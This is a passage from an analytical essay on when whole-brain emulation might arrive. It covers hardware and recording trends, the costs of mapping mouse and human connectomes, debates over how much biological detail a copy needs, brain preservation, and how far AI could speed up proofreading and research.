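| S-curve, 2006 data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| S-curve, 2001 data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% |
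| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None | Usually hardware |

Of the inputs he varied, the shape of the hardware curve matters most. Using an exponential instead of an S-curve delays the median by 51 years, even though the exponential has no ceiling. This is because a single exponential follows the slower average growth of the whole record, while an S-curve can follow the faster growth after 2000. The older data gives the earliest median among runs that produce an emulation, but more than half of its runs never do, so there is no median year across all of them.

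Sandberg writes that the alternative fits "do not change the conclusions drastically". This is fair if the conclusion is that emulation could go from very unlikely to quite likely within a few decades, but 51 years is a drastic change for anyone who wants a date. The data also barely constrain the curves. For 2100, the 90% range of computing power per dollar covers 37 orders of magnitude, and its upper end would require each dollar to buy hundreds of kilograms of matter computing at the physical limit.

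Sandberg did not publish a similar test of the other inputs, so the model doesn't show whether hardware matters more than, for example, the spread he chose for neuroscience. That spread is the model's weakest input. Sandberg calls interpreting the scans the hardest part to estimate, because nobody will know which past projects it resembles until they have learned a good deal about the problem. He describes the whole model as little more than a combination of his own guesses. The model is useful because anyone who disagrees with a guess can change it and run the model again.

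How much warning people would get also depends on which part is ready last. If hardware is the obstacle, researchers will emulate small animals first and work upwards as computers improve. If neuroscience is the obstacle, a human emulation could come soon after a breakthrough, perhaps following decades in which the field seemed stalled. By then computers might be powerful enough to run a great many copies at once.

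### From a shortage of computers to a shortage of data

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning facilities to be the main constraints. Zanichelli and colleagues now think the main barrier is a lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. The worm is the best evidence for this. According to Schons, a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, several times as many as the worm has. A gaming computer can now run as many as a fruit fly has. Researchers still haven't emulated either animal, so computing can't be the only obstacle.

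For mammals, hardware still matters, mostly because it is difficult to store the model and move data between chips fast enough. Rerunning Sandberg's model today would probably produce fewer runs in which hardware was the last requirement to be met. The forecast would not be more precise, though, because, as Sandberg points out, faster hardware makes the date depend more on scanning and neuroscience, which are harder to predict.

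Neural recording has a measurable trend. Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons recorded at the same time by the number of useful samples taken from each per second, up to 200. In the 1980s, Schons writes, electrodes followed perhaps five cells 200 times a second, which makes 1,000 samples a second. Microscopes can now follow a million cells about 20 times a second, which makes 20 million, an improvement of about 20,000-fold over 40 years. Schons mistakenly gives the result as 10⁶ and the improvement as a thousandfold. Recording every neuron would take 14 billion samples a second in a mouse, 700 times the current figure, and 17.2 trillion in a human, 860,000 times the current figure.

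The implied date depends on the growth rate the forecaster picks. Zanichelli and colleagues report roughly a hundredfold improvement since 2008, or tenfold every eight and a half years. If that continued from 2025, recording would reach the mouse figure in about 2049 and the human figure in about 2075. In their short summary, they describe data acquisition as growing only fivefold a decade since the 1980s, which would move the dates to about 2066 and 2110.

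Even the later dates may be too early. Physical limits may cap the number of neurons that can be recorded at once, so the trend may never reach whole mammalian brains. The measure also ignores how long a recording lasts. A ten-minute recording of a whole mouse brain would count as a success, though in ten minutes a mouse shows very little of what it can do. For mammals, these dates are better read as a sign of how far away full recording is than as forecasts.

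For animals with fewer than a million neurons, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, which reprints a revised version of the survey's executive summary, describes whole-brain recording as plausible in the coming years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an emulation project at this scale would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons thinks an accurate and well-tested model of such a brain could take three to eight years, which from early 2026 means 2029 to 2034. He says he bases this on dozens of conversations with experts and guesses informed by trends, rather than on a model like Sandberg's. Much of this timeline depends on funding.

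### What a mouse connectome would cost

Sandberg's model budgets for the computer but not for the scanning, which he lists among the things to improve. The most detailed public estimate comes from a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British charity that funds medical research, on mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. According to Schons's summary, twenty microscopes would run continuously for about five years and produce some 500 petabytes of images, at a cost of $200–300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. The whole project could take up to 17 years, so if it had started in 2023, it would finish by about 2040.

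Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* recommends a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. It estimates that manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. No funder would pay for that, so reaching the goal depends on finding a way to avoid most of the proofreading.

*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) estimates that aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer, a step that summaries often leave out, would cost about $400 million a year for two years. Payne attributes more than 95% of the total cost to proofreading. His own figures for the other steps imply a share between 86% and 95%, which still makes proofreading the first cost to reduce.

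Imaging, alignment and tracing would cost $1.0–1.1 billion for one mouse brain even if no proofreading were needed, and Payne estimates that storing the raw images in the cloud would add more than $1 billion. Any plan to map a mouse brain for $1 billion or less therefore also needs cheaper imaging and computing, and a way to compress or discard images as they arrive.

The estimates for a single mouse neuron also differ. Spread over 70 million neurons, Wellcome's proofreading bill is $100–300 per neuron, and 100,000 person-years is roughly three working hours per neuron. Schons gives about $1,000 per rodent neuron for proofreading alone, and says that a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At that price, proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion. Some of the gap may come from how thoroughly people correct each neuron, since getting the main branches right costs much less than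 checking every twig. A forecaster still has to choose a starting cost, and these estimates differ by a factor of three to ten.

Payne works for E11 Bio, a non-profit that labels neurons with combinations of proteins so that software can tell them apart. In December 2024 he predicted that this could cut the cost a hundredfold and make a whole mouse connectome possible by the end of 2029. A hundredfold cut to all of Wellcome's costs would bring the total to between $80 million and $220 million. Payne has an interest in the method, but his forecast will be easy to check because it gives a date and a quantity.

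### From cost per neuron to a year

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the full cost of mapping and checking one neuron, adjusted for inflation, fell from about $16,500 for the worm connectome of 1986 to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. In their short summary, they project that it will fall towards $1 by 2030. Their chart of these costs also marks the budgets at which larger maps might become affordable, which are $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human.

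Dividing each budget by the number of neurons gives the cost to aim for:

- Mouse: $1 billion ÷ 70 million neurons = about $14.30 per neuron
- Human: $100 billion ÷ 86 billion neurons = about $1.16 per neuron

The waiting time is *T* × log₁₀(current cost ÷ target cost), where *T* is now the number of years in which the cost falls tenfold. From 1986 to 2025 the cost fell 165-fold, so *T* was 17.6 years. For the cost to fall from $100 in 2025 to $1 in 2030, *T* would have to be 2.5 years. The projection therefore depends on costs starting to fall seven times as fast as they did from 1986 to 2025.

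This is easy to miss when looking only at the two ends of the chart. If the cost fell at a steady rate from $16,000 in 1986 to $1 in 2030, it would have passed the mouse target in 2018, when nobody could have mapped a mouse brain for anything near $1 billion.

The table counts from 2025. "Half speed" means that each tenfold fall takes twice as long from then on.

| Starting cost and trend | Mouse | Human | Mouse, half speed | Human, half speed |
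|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100, past trend | 2040 | 2059 | 2055 | 2093 |
| $100, projected trend | 2027 | 2030 | 2029 | 2035 |
| $1,000, past trend | 2057 | 2077 | 2090 | 2128 |
| $1,000, projected trend | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 | 2040 |

Halving the speed of either trend doubles the wait, which adds only a few years on the projected trend but moves the human date from 2059 to 2093 on the past trend. The choice between the two trends matters even more than the starting cost. The case for the projected trend is that better software and protein labels will soon remove most of the proofreading (a later section considers how far AI can do this). The past trend has been observed, but in too few completed projects to treat it as a law.

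The $1,000 rows are probably the fairer starting point for mammals. The historical trend compares worms, flies and fish, whose neurons are small. Schons reports that a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, compared with 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Mouse neurons also take up more space, so they cost more to image. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but Payne puts its brain volume at about 6,500 times the fly's, and Collins and colleagues put it at more than 28,000 times. The cost per neuron could therefore rise between fish and mouse even as the technology improves.

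Volume is an even bigger problem for the human brain, which Collins and colleagues put at about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. At Wellcome's prices, imaging alone would cost $480–720 billion and take 48,000 microscopes five years, so a human connectome would far exceed the $100 billion budget even if proofreading were free. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a much lower estimate of around $100 billion with electron microscopes. It estimates perhaps $4 billion with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that cheaper light microscopes can show its synapses. The $4 billion figure assumes that someone can combine the fastest existing microscopes with the best existing way of preparing tissue. The author made these rough calculations with the help of an AI model, but they show how much any date for the human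 brain depends on replacing electron microscopes.

The dates also depend on the assumed budget. If a funder would pay only $1 billion for a human connectome, the target cost would fall to about one cent per neuron, and the date in the first row would move from 2059 to 2094. Each year in the table is when a project becomes affordable, not when it finishes. Under Wellcome's plan, for example, the team needs five years to image a mouse brain before it can complete the map.

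### Why a connectome date is only a lower bound

Under the minimal definition given earlier, an emulation must be based on an accurate map of the synapses, so it cannot be built before the connectome is mapped. It can come much later. The worm's connectome was mapped forty years ago, and the worm has still not been emulated.

A team that has mapped a mammal's brain will still need rules for predicting activity from structure and chemistry, and nobody has established those rules yet. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes a widening gap between the size of the connectomes researchers can map and their ability to record activity across them. So completing a connectome earlier may not bring emulation any sooner.

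The team may also have mapped the wrong things. If modellers later discover that they need to know which receptors each synapse carried, they cannot go back to the original tissue, and somebody will have to scan another brain. An emulation might therefore not use a connectome made in 2035.

This makes connectome dates more useful for ruling out early emulations than for supporting them. Someone who expects a human connectome in 2059 should give very little probability to a human emulation by 2050, while someone who expects it in 2030 can conclude only that wiring will not be what delays emulation. The earliest possible date for an emulation depends on when the connectome is actually completed, so if that happens ten years sooner than forecast, an emulation could also come sooner than the forecaster had thought possible.

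Schons gives dates for the emulations themselves, provided that someone first emulates a brain of under a million neurons. He suggests the 2030s for a convincing mouse emulation, at about $1 billion, and the late 2040s for a human one, at tens of billions. He says the mouse could take ten years longer, the human 20 to 50 years longer, and the costs could easily be ten times higher. His human date is about fifteen years earlier than Sandberg's median, but the longest delay he allows would move it to the end of the century. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not preserve any one person's memories.

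His figures depend on prices falling a long way first. At current equipment costs, and with proofreading already almost fully automated, he estimates the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, more than he allows for the whole emulation.

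## How much biological detail to assume

The critical scale is the coarsest level of physical detail that a copy has to capture to behave like the original. The scale a forecaster assumes can move the forecast by decades. On the slow hardware trend in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, simulating the chemicals inside each part of a cell, rather than just spiking neurons, delays an affordable computer by 45 years. A finer scale also requires preserving and measuring more of the tissue, and nobody has a price trend for that. Neuroscientists disagree about the scale (see the section on surveys), so a forecaster has to weigh the arguments.

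### The genome as a limit on complexity

Kurzweil argues that the brain's design must be simple enough to work out, because the genome that produces it is small. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes the calculation from a press report of Kurzweil's 2010 talk:

1. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes (750 million, to be exact).
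2. Much of the genome is repetitive, and lossless compression reduces it to about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
4. At 25 bytes a line, this is equivalent to a million lines of code.

According to the report, the computational neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines of code, a modest size for a program, might be enough to simulate the brain.

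Myers replied that the genome does not contain the brain's design. It codes for a set of molecular tools and for rules about when cells use them, and a brain forms only as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. Anyone who wanted to get from the code to a brain would have to simulate all of that development. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which by his reckoning Kurzweil would compress to about 12 bytes. RHEB helps to activate one complex of proteins and inhibits another. Biologists learned this from experiments, because nobody could read it off the sequence. (The 12 bytes are a little unfair, since most of the repetition in the genome lies outside the genes, and a gene would compress much less.)

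Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive a brain from the genome. He used the genome only to set an upper limit on how much information the brain's design can contain before the brain interacts with its environment. He added that the brain contains repeated structures, such as a module of four types of neuron that occurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum. The neurologist Steven Novella, who reviewed the exchange in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), accepted the clarification but not the limit. He pointed out that no brain exists before it interacts with an environment. The visual cortex organises itself in response to sight, and the language areas need exposure to speech. The modules also connect differently each time they occur, so describing one module and repeating it would leave out much of the design.

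The disagreement is easier to judge as an inequality:

information in the design ≤ information in the genome + information in everything that reads the genome

Kurzweil counts only the information in the genome. Novella is right that other sources add some, including the chemistry of the cell and the sights and sounds of infancy. But they may not add much. Children who grow up in very different surroundings all develop working brains, so the brain's general design can depend only on what those surroundings have in common. Kurzweil's limit may well be about right as a rough count of bits.

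A design that takes little information to specify can still be hard to work out. A good random-number generator can fill a hard disk from a 32-byte key, and nobody can recover the key from the disk. *C. elegans* is a more direct test. Its genome has about 100 million base pairs, or 25 million bytes uncompressed. By Kurzweil's method, the design of the entire worm needs no more information than he allows for the human brain, yet researchers still can't emulate the worm. Myers similarly argued in *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015) that biologists can read the letters of a genome quickly, but explaining how those letters become a cell is a separate problem, and counting them doesn't help.

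Even if the limit is correct, it applies only to reverse-engineering. To emulate a particular brain, modellers also need that brain's own connections, for which the roadmap allows 8,000 terabytes at the level of spiking neurons, about 300 million times Kurzweil's 25 million bytes. The size of the genome also doesn't settle the critical scale, because a short genome could build a brain in which fine chemical detail matters. Forecasters can take the limit as a reason to think that the brain's principles are finite in number, but they shouldn't change their predicted dates because of it.

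### Fixing a brain and what survives

Writing about emulation in *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), Myers argued that nobody can fix brain tissue in a lifelike state. He had spent years preparing zebrafish brains for the electron microscope. Strong aldehydes, which cross-link the molecules in a cell, take hundreds of milliseconds to act even in small specimens, and by then the cells have begun to degenerate. Slamming a specimen against a block cooled to liquid-helium temperatures takes only 0.1 milliseconds, but it preserves tissue well only within 5 microns of the surface. By 20 microns, ice crystals have disrupted the tissue. He concluded that someone could, at best, preserve the outermost layer of cells in a human brain.

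He also listed what a scan would have to record, including which genes are active in every nucleus, the rare molecules in every dendritic spine (a tiny bump on a neuron that receives a synapse), the molecules in transit along each branch and the concentration of every ion in every compartment. In effect, he was claiming that the critical scale is close to single molecules. His complaint about fixation rests on this claim, because whether fixation is good enough depends on what it has to preserve.

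In a LessWrong discussion, *PZ Myers on the Infeasibility of Whole Brain Emulation*, several people replied that the roadmap includes many levels coarser than molecules. One of them quoted Myers agreeing that somebody who worked out the inputs and outputs of a brain region, such as the nucleus accumbens, could model it without knowing what every molecule was doing. But Myers insisted that somebody who sliced and scanned a brain without understanding its components would have to capture every molecule. Another commenter pointed out that this skips from whole regions to molecules and leaves out the neuron, the component most people who expect emulation propose to model.

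Myers was also wrong to think that an emulated brain couldn't run faster than a real one without upsetting the timing it depends on. Every delay in a simulation runs on the same clock, so a faster computer shortens them all in proportion. He then objected that the body and surroundings would have to speed up too. They would, but this would add very little to the computing.

His case about fixation looks weaker than it did in 2012. In 2015, researchers at 21st Century Medicine, a Californian company, published aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation. They pump glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels, so it reaches deep tissue from nearby capillaries instead of soaking in from the surface. Then they add enough antifreeze for the brain to cool to −135 °C as a glass, without forming ice. The Register's *Boffins freeze brains, then thaw them* (2016) covered the prize they won for preserving a rabbit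 brain. Preserving a pig brain won the larger prize in 2018.

The Brain Preservation Foundation, which awarded both prizes, sent its president, Kenneth Hayworth, to watch the team rewarm and dissect the pig brain, and he took samples away for imaging. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* reports that the synapses looked as good as those in ordinary laboratory specimens and that the neurons' branches appeared traceable. The main flaw was abnormal clumps of lipid inside cells, which did not seem to interfere with tracing. Some of the samples came from white matter, far deeper than Myers's 20 microns. But the image volumes listed for download total less than a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre, so the images are much better evidence that fixation works deep in the brain than that someone could trace every branch across a whole brain.

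In *Structural brain preservation*, McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) review what the method keeps and loses. Several of them work for organisations that promote or study brain preservation, but they are frank about the losses. The table compares Myers's list with their account.

| What Myers wants recorded | After aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation | Would a copy need it? |
|---|---|---|
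| Ion concentrations | Altered or lost | Probably not the exact values; patients keep their memories after surgery that temporarily stops the brain's electrical activity |
| Rare molecules in each spine | Most proteins stay in place, but cross-linking may change their shape | Probably those that set the strength of the synapse |
| Gene activity in each nucleus | DNA and RNA mostly remain, but cross-linking makes DNA hard to sequence | Disputed; most neuroscientists look for memory mainly at the synapse |
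| Molecules in transit | Glutaraldehyde fixes most proteins within minutes; small molecules shift | Unlikely, since they keep moving while memories last |

The surgical evidence is good, but it comes from living cells, which rebuild their own ion gradients when surgeons warm a patient up again. An emulation would need rules for what each cell would have rebuilt, which depends on the cell's pumps and channels. These are proteins, so the fixed tissue should still contain most of them, but someone has to identify and count them.

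Myers's remaining question is whether any scanner can record the chemistry, and none can yet record all of it. Researchers can label a few chosen proteins at a time. McKenzie (2026) tested expansion microscopy on cortex from eight banked human brains, which pathologists had collected between 40 minutes and 91 hours after death. The method resolved synapses less finely than electron microscopy but could show where labelled proteins were. If researchers knew which few dozen molecules mattered, they could perhaps map them all this way, but nobody knows yet which ones do.

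For people who want their own brains preserved, timing may be a bigger obstacle than chemistry. No one has shown that the method preserves the connectome of a whole human brain. In 2026 Nectome, a company co-founded by the method's lead developer, reported work in pigs on a version designed for people to use after physician-assisted death. Future Timeline (2026) notes that the work had not been peer-reviewed. According to a newspaper report quoted in *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026), the team found that it had to start washing out the blood and fixing the brain within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, before clotting blocked the vessels. The procedure could rarely start that soon after an unexpected death.

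The damage from a delay isn't necessarily total. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* describes a human brain that was short of oxygen for two days before death and was treated three hours after death, with antifreeze alone. The tissue shrank severely. Researchers could still identify some synapses in it after four years in liquid nitrogen, but that is much less than tracing all the connections between them.

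### Hanson and Jones on signals and molecules

Robin Hanson, the economist who argued with Kling, thinks most of the brain's chemistry will turn out not to matter. Evolution shaped brains to turn inputs into useful outputs reliably. A device can do that only if its signals are rarely disturbed by unrelated events inside it, such as growth, repair and random jostling. He infers that a brain must carry its signals in a small share of its physical variables, largely isolated from the rest. A modeller who finds those variables, and the rule by which each cell changes them, can ignore everything else. As evidence, Hanson's *Reply to Jones on Ems* cites the 200,000 people who then had cochlear implants.

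A 2012 Econlib post called Hanson's treatment of the mind as a signal processor sleight of hand. It argued that if every object counts as a signal processor, calling the mind one implies nothing, and a rock could be "uploaded" too. The objection would be fair if Hanson relied only on the label, but he also claims that natural selection has favoured brains whose outputs stay reliable despite internal disturbance, which is not true of rocks. Researchers could test his claim by slightly disturbing a neuron's chemistry and checking whether its signals change.

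The physicist Richard Jones gives a better counterargument in *Your mind will not be uploaded*. He explains that engineers can simulate a phone's processor, even though no two processors are identical atom by atom, because they designed its transistors with sharp thresholds. Small physical differences therefore don't affect whether a circuit registers a 0 or a 1, and a simulation can reproduce the chip's digital layer without modelling the physics underneath. Nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect such a layer there. Brain activity also keeps changing the physical structure that carries it, as synapses strengthen, weaken and form.

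Jones argues that the molecule is the basic unit of computation in living things. A protein can work like a logic gate, changing shape and switching its activity when particular chemicals bind to it. An amoeba finds food using networks of such proteins, without any neurons. Neurons inherited this machinery and added fast electrical signals. Ion channels open when the voltage changes their shape, and chains of other shape-changing proteins adjust the synapses. Jones concludes that a true simulation would have to work at the molecular scale, and that no foreseeable computer could do this for a whole brain.

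Hanson replies that evolution does produce modular designs, such as organs, and that engineers already make chips that rewire themselves. He also points out that lungs and bones are made of molecules, yet people have built working replacements for various organs without modelling those molecules.

The history of neuroscience supports this last reply. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley predicted the shape of a nerve impulse with equations for the average flow of ions through a membrane, more than twenty years before anyone recorded from a single ion channel. Averages work when there are many molecules. If a patch of membrane has *N* independent channels, each open half the time, the number open typically varies by about 1/√*N* of its average. With 10,000 channels that is 1%, and with 100 it is 10%. A model of a small synapse may therefore need to include randomness, but it can draw random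 numbers instead of following every molecule.

Jones also suggests, very tentatively, that that randomness may come from quantum effects that no computer could copy even in principle. But a second run of the same living brain would also differ from the first, so it makes little sense to require a copy to predict exactly what a person will do. A fair test would be whether the copy behaves in the same range of ways as the original, and about as often in each way.

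Cochlear implants are weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. An implant replaces several thousand sensory cells with at most a couple of dozen electrodes, which does show that the brain can use a very crude copy of a natural signal. But users often need months to learn to understand speech through one, and that learning happens in the living brain. A whole-brain emulation would have no original brain left to adapt to the errors. The ear also passes a signal on, whereas much of the brain stores what it has learned, and no implant has replaced a part that does that. Finally, engineers built the implant by working out what the ear does with sound, so it is more an example of reverse-engineering than of copying.

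Jones's strongest argument is that the equations for a synapse contain numbers that a wiring diagram doesn't supply, and that these numbers differ from one synapse to the next and change over time. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum collects evidence for this in *Everything and More*. In *C. elegans*, neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse and can switch a cell from steady firing to bursts or silence a whole circuit. Drugs can put people to sleep or make them hallucinate, probably without altering any connections. Mandelbaum argues that if properties below the level of the neuron matter, emulation may be much further off than even sceptics assume.

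His evidence is enough to rule out the bare connectome as the critical scale, but it doesn't show that an emulation must copy the brain molecule by molecule, which he raises as a possibility. A drug is a single substance that spreads through the brain and affects billions of synapses at once, so a model might capture its effects by tracking the local concentrations of perhaps a few hundred chemicals, a level of detail the roadmap already includes.

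Hanson and Jones disagree less about measurement than their exchange suggests. Hanson says that most people who think emulation is possible expect scans to need a lot of chemical as well as spatial detail. Jones has shown that scans need to capture chemical detail, but not that the simulation has to follow every molecule. Neither helps much with predicting when emulation will arrive, though Jones is confident that nobody now alive will be uploaded. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects people to understand how brain cells process signals "within a millennium at the most", so a forecaster could accept his whole argument and still expect no emulation this century.

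### Copying a brain without understanding it

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety research, quotes the passage from Hanson's book and disputes it. Hanson's approach is to model each kind of neuron, connect the models according to the scan and run the result. Byrnes doubts that anyone could get this to work without first understanding what the circuits do. He argues that builders who don't know what a part is for can't tell whether they have measured the right things about it, though he doesn't claim that every molecule matters.

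One of his examples is the release of milk. When a young animal suckles, cells in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood. The cells seemed to have no synapses or electrical junctions linking them, so nobody knew what synchronised them. Researchers needed about twenty years to explain it, even though the cells were unusually accessible and the researchers knew exactly what behaviour they were trying to reproduce. In the model they published in 2008, the cells release oxytocin and other signalling chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and these chemicals spread through the surrounding fluid. A connectome would not show this chemical signalling between the cells.

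Byrnes also describes how animals learn to avoid a food that made them ill. The aversion forms if nausea begins a few hours after a new taste, but not if it begins within minutes or after several days. A 2015 study found a likely mechanism in the insular cortex, where a new taste sets off two molecular changes in the neurons. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, but one lasts until about three hours after it and the other until about eight. Someone who tested these neurons in a dish and assumed that their responses depended only on the previous few seconds would get different results from the same input at different times, and the data would seem to make no sense.

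The best reply is that an emulator has to know what a neuron does, but not why. For each type of cell, the model needs a rule of this form:

(next state, output) = *f*(current state, input)

In the taste neurons, the current state includes those two slow molecular changes. A researcher who left them out would get inconsistent results from *f* and could tell that a variable was missing, even without knowing about food poisoning. Longer recordings and chemical measurements could then identify it. Likewise, researchers could have included the milk mechanism in a model by systematically surveying which cells release oxytocin and which have receptors for it, without asking what the mechanism was for.

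This reply works in principle, but it makes the job very large. Inconsistent results can also come from noise, and nobody has a complete list of possible hidden variables to check. Some receptors set off chains of reactions that can change almost anything about a cell, over seconds to days. Someone with a theory of the circuit can judge which of these changes the model can safely leave out. Without a theory, the only guide is whether the finished model behaves like the animal, and if it doesn't, there may be thousands of possible reasons.

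A commenter on Byrnes's post proposes a way to avoid the problem. Researchers would record a mouse in an enclosure full of sensors, train an artificial neural network to behave the same way, and later learn to predict such networks from brain scans. The result might behave convincingly like a mouse, but it would start out as a simulation rather than an emulation, and it could miss any memory that the mouse never acted on during the recording.

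Byrnes is more hopeful about reverse-engineering the brain first and then loading a particular person's connections into the result. He guesses that the brain has at most a few thousand distinct functional parts, since only about 20,000 genes have to specify them and the rest of the body. This is a more careful version of Kurzweil's argument. If a thousand parts each took one research group twenty years, as the milk reflex did, a thousand groups would still have to work for twenty years. Better tools should shorten that, but some parts will be harder.

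Byrnes stresses that both routes start with a human connectome, so this dispute affects how long the work takes after mapping, not when mapping should begin. A forecaster who finds his examples convincing should allow decades rather than years between the first human connectome and the first emulation.

### Experiments that could settle the scale

Arguments from evolution or the genome probably can't tell us much more about how much detail is needed. Researchers could make progress by adding detail to a model of a small animal until more detail stops helping. They could use one set of worm data to build a model with point neurons, another with branching neurons and ion currents, and a third that also tracks neuropeptides and other chemicals. They would then test how well each model predicts the responses of the worm's neurons when an experimenter activates one of them, using data held back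 from the fitting. No model can be expected to match one worm better than a second worm does. If the point-neuron model matches as well as a second worm, the critical scale for those responses is coarse, but if only the chemical model does, Jones and Mandelbaum are right about the worm.

A failure would be harder to interpret, since a detailed model can do badly just because nobody has measured its parameters well. Experimenters can reduce this problem by removing a mechanism from both the animal and the model. For example, some mutant worms release far fewer neuropeptides than normal. If a model that includes peptides can predict how these mutants differ from other worms, and a model built on wiring alone cannot, the emulation should include peptides.

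To test Byrnes's worry about slow hidden states, researchers could repeatedly give an animal the same stimulus while varying what happened to it several hours earlier. The recordings would have to last much longer than the few minutes now usual in worms. A crab or lobster may be a better subject. About thirty neurons control the rhythm of its stomach, and their wiring has been known for decades. According to a history of neuroscience that Byrnes quotes, researchers still can't fully explain how this circuit works, partly because the same neuron can behave differently in different individuals. If a team could predict one animal's rhythm from its wiring and chemistry before recording it, that would be good evidence that the team's list of variables was complete.

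Memory has to be tested separately, because a model can respond normally and still have lost what the animal learned. Researchers could train some flies to avoid one odour and some to avoid another, preserve their brains, and ask a second team to identify which odour each fly had learned to avoid. With twenty flies, guessing would get fifteen or more right only about 2% of the time. If the second team succeeded using electron microscope images alone, the memory would be visible in the structure of the synapses. If it succeeded only after labelling particular proteins, those proteins would have to be scanned too. McKenzie and colleagues say that uncertainty about what to preserve will remain at least until someone can reliably decode memories from preserved brains.

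Results from worms may not carry over to mammals. Few worm neurons seem to spike, and worms may rely more on slow chemical signals than mammals do, so emulating a worm could require more chemical detail per cell. Flies and larval zebrafish are a better guide, because many of their neurons spike. If point-neuron models fail in the worm but succeed in the fish, the early dates for human emulation become more plausible. If they fail in the fish too, forecasters should stop using dates for human emulation that assume point neurons are enough.

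## How far AI could shorten the timeline

Sandberg's 2014 model had no input for machines doing the research. Since about 2023, forecasters have often given one date assuming AI progress stays modest and a separate estimate counted from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. If that is right, AGI will come before most of the dates for human emulation discussed so far.

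How much this helps depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If a share *p* of a project's time goes on steps that AI makes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI made 70% of a twenty-year project a hundred times faster, the project would still take about six years, because the other 30% would take as long as before. Making the accelerated steps instantaneous would save less than two months more. Schons expects AI to accelerate some parts of emulation enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of sequential steps, many of which involve physical work on tissue.

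### Which steps AI can speed up

In 2023 several people interested in emulation, including Sandberg, discussed a fast plan for it on LessWrong. The discussion, *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, includes a ranking of the steps by how soon AI could accelerate them. The first is tracing neurons through images, because deep learning was already doing it by 2017. The next are modelling the brain's activity from its wiring, getting more information from less light in microscopes, and engineering the microscopes and tissue-handling machines. The last is planning the manufacture and repair of a huge fleet of microscopes.

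AI could also help design experiments. Sandberg suggested testing scanning methods on a simulated brain. Researchers would take an artificial network whose computation they already know, convert it into realistic neurons, place these in a model of brain tissue, simulate a scan, and check whether their software recovers the original network. An AI system could repeat this thousands of times because every step runs on a computer. But the test can't reveal a biological mechanism that nobody thought to include in the model.

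Other steps have minimum times. According to the memo, neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before experiments can begin, and preparing a human brain chemically takes several weeks no matter how many machines are available. Animal experiments can take even longer. To check that an emulated mouse changes over six months as a real one does, researchers have to observe a real mouse for six months.

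### Proofreading a human brain

AI has already made a large, measured difference to proofreading. In the published cubic millimetre of human cortex, the memo reports, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. For a whole human brain that comes to

3.5 hours × 86 billion neurons ≈ 300 billion hours

or a year's work for 150 million people. Even this may be too low, because many axons leave a cubic millimetre of tissue and nobody had to follow them any further.

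In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a system trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. It scores each possible join between two fragments by whether the result has a plausible shape for a neuron. Schons says that it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold and allows proofreading of about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. These two figures lead to quite different estimates for a human brain. The costs below assume $50 an hour, within the range implied by Wellcome's estimate for the mouse.

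| Assumption | Hours | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 hours per neuron | 300 billion | 150 million | $15 trillion |
| The same, reduced 80-fold | 3.8 billion | 1.9 million | $190 billion |
| 67,200 cubic microns per hour | 18 billion | 9 million | $900 billion |

The last row is probably the better guide. At that speed a mouse neuron takes about six minutes, so an 80-fold gain implies it used to take eight or nine hours. Dividing 3.5 hours by 80 therefore exaggerates the improvement. Human neurons are also more spread out than mouse neurons, so there is more tissue to check for each one.

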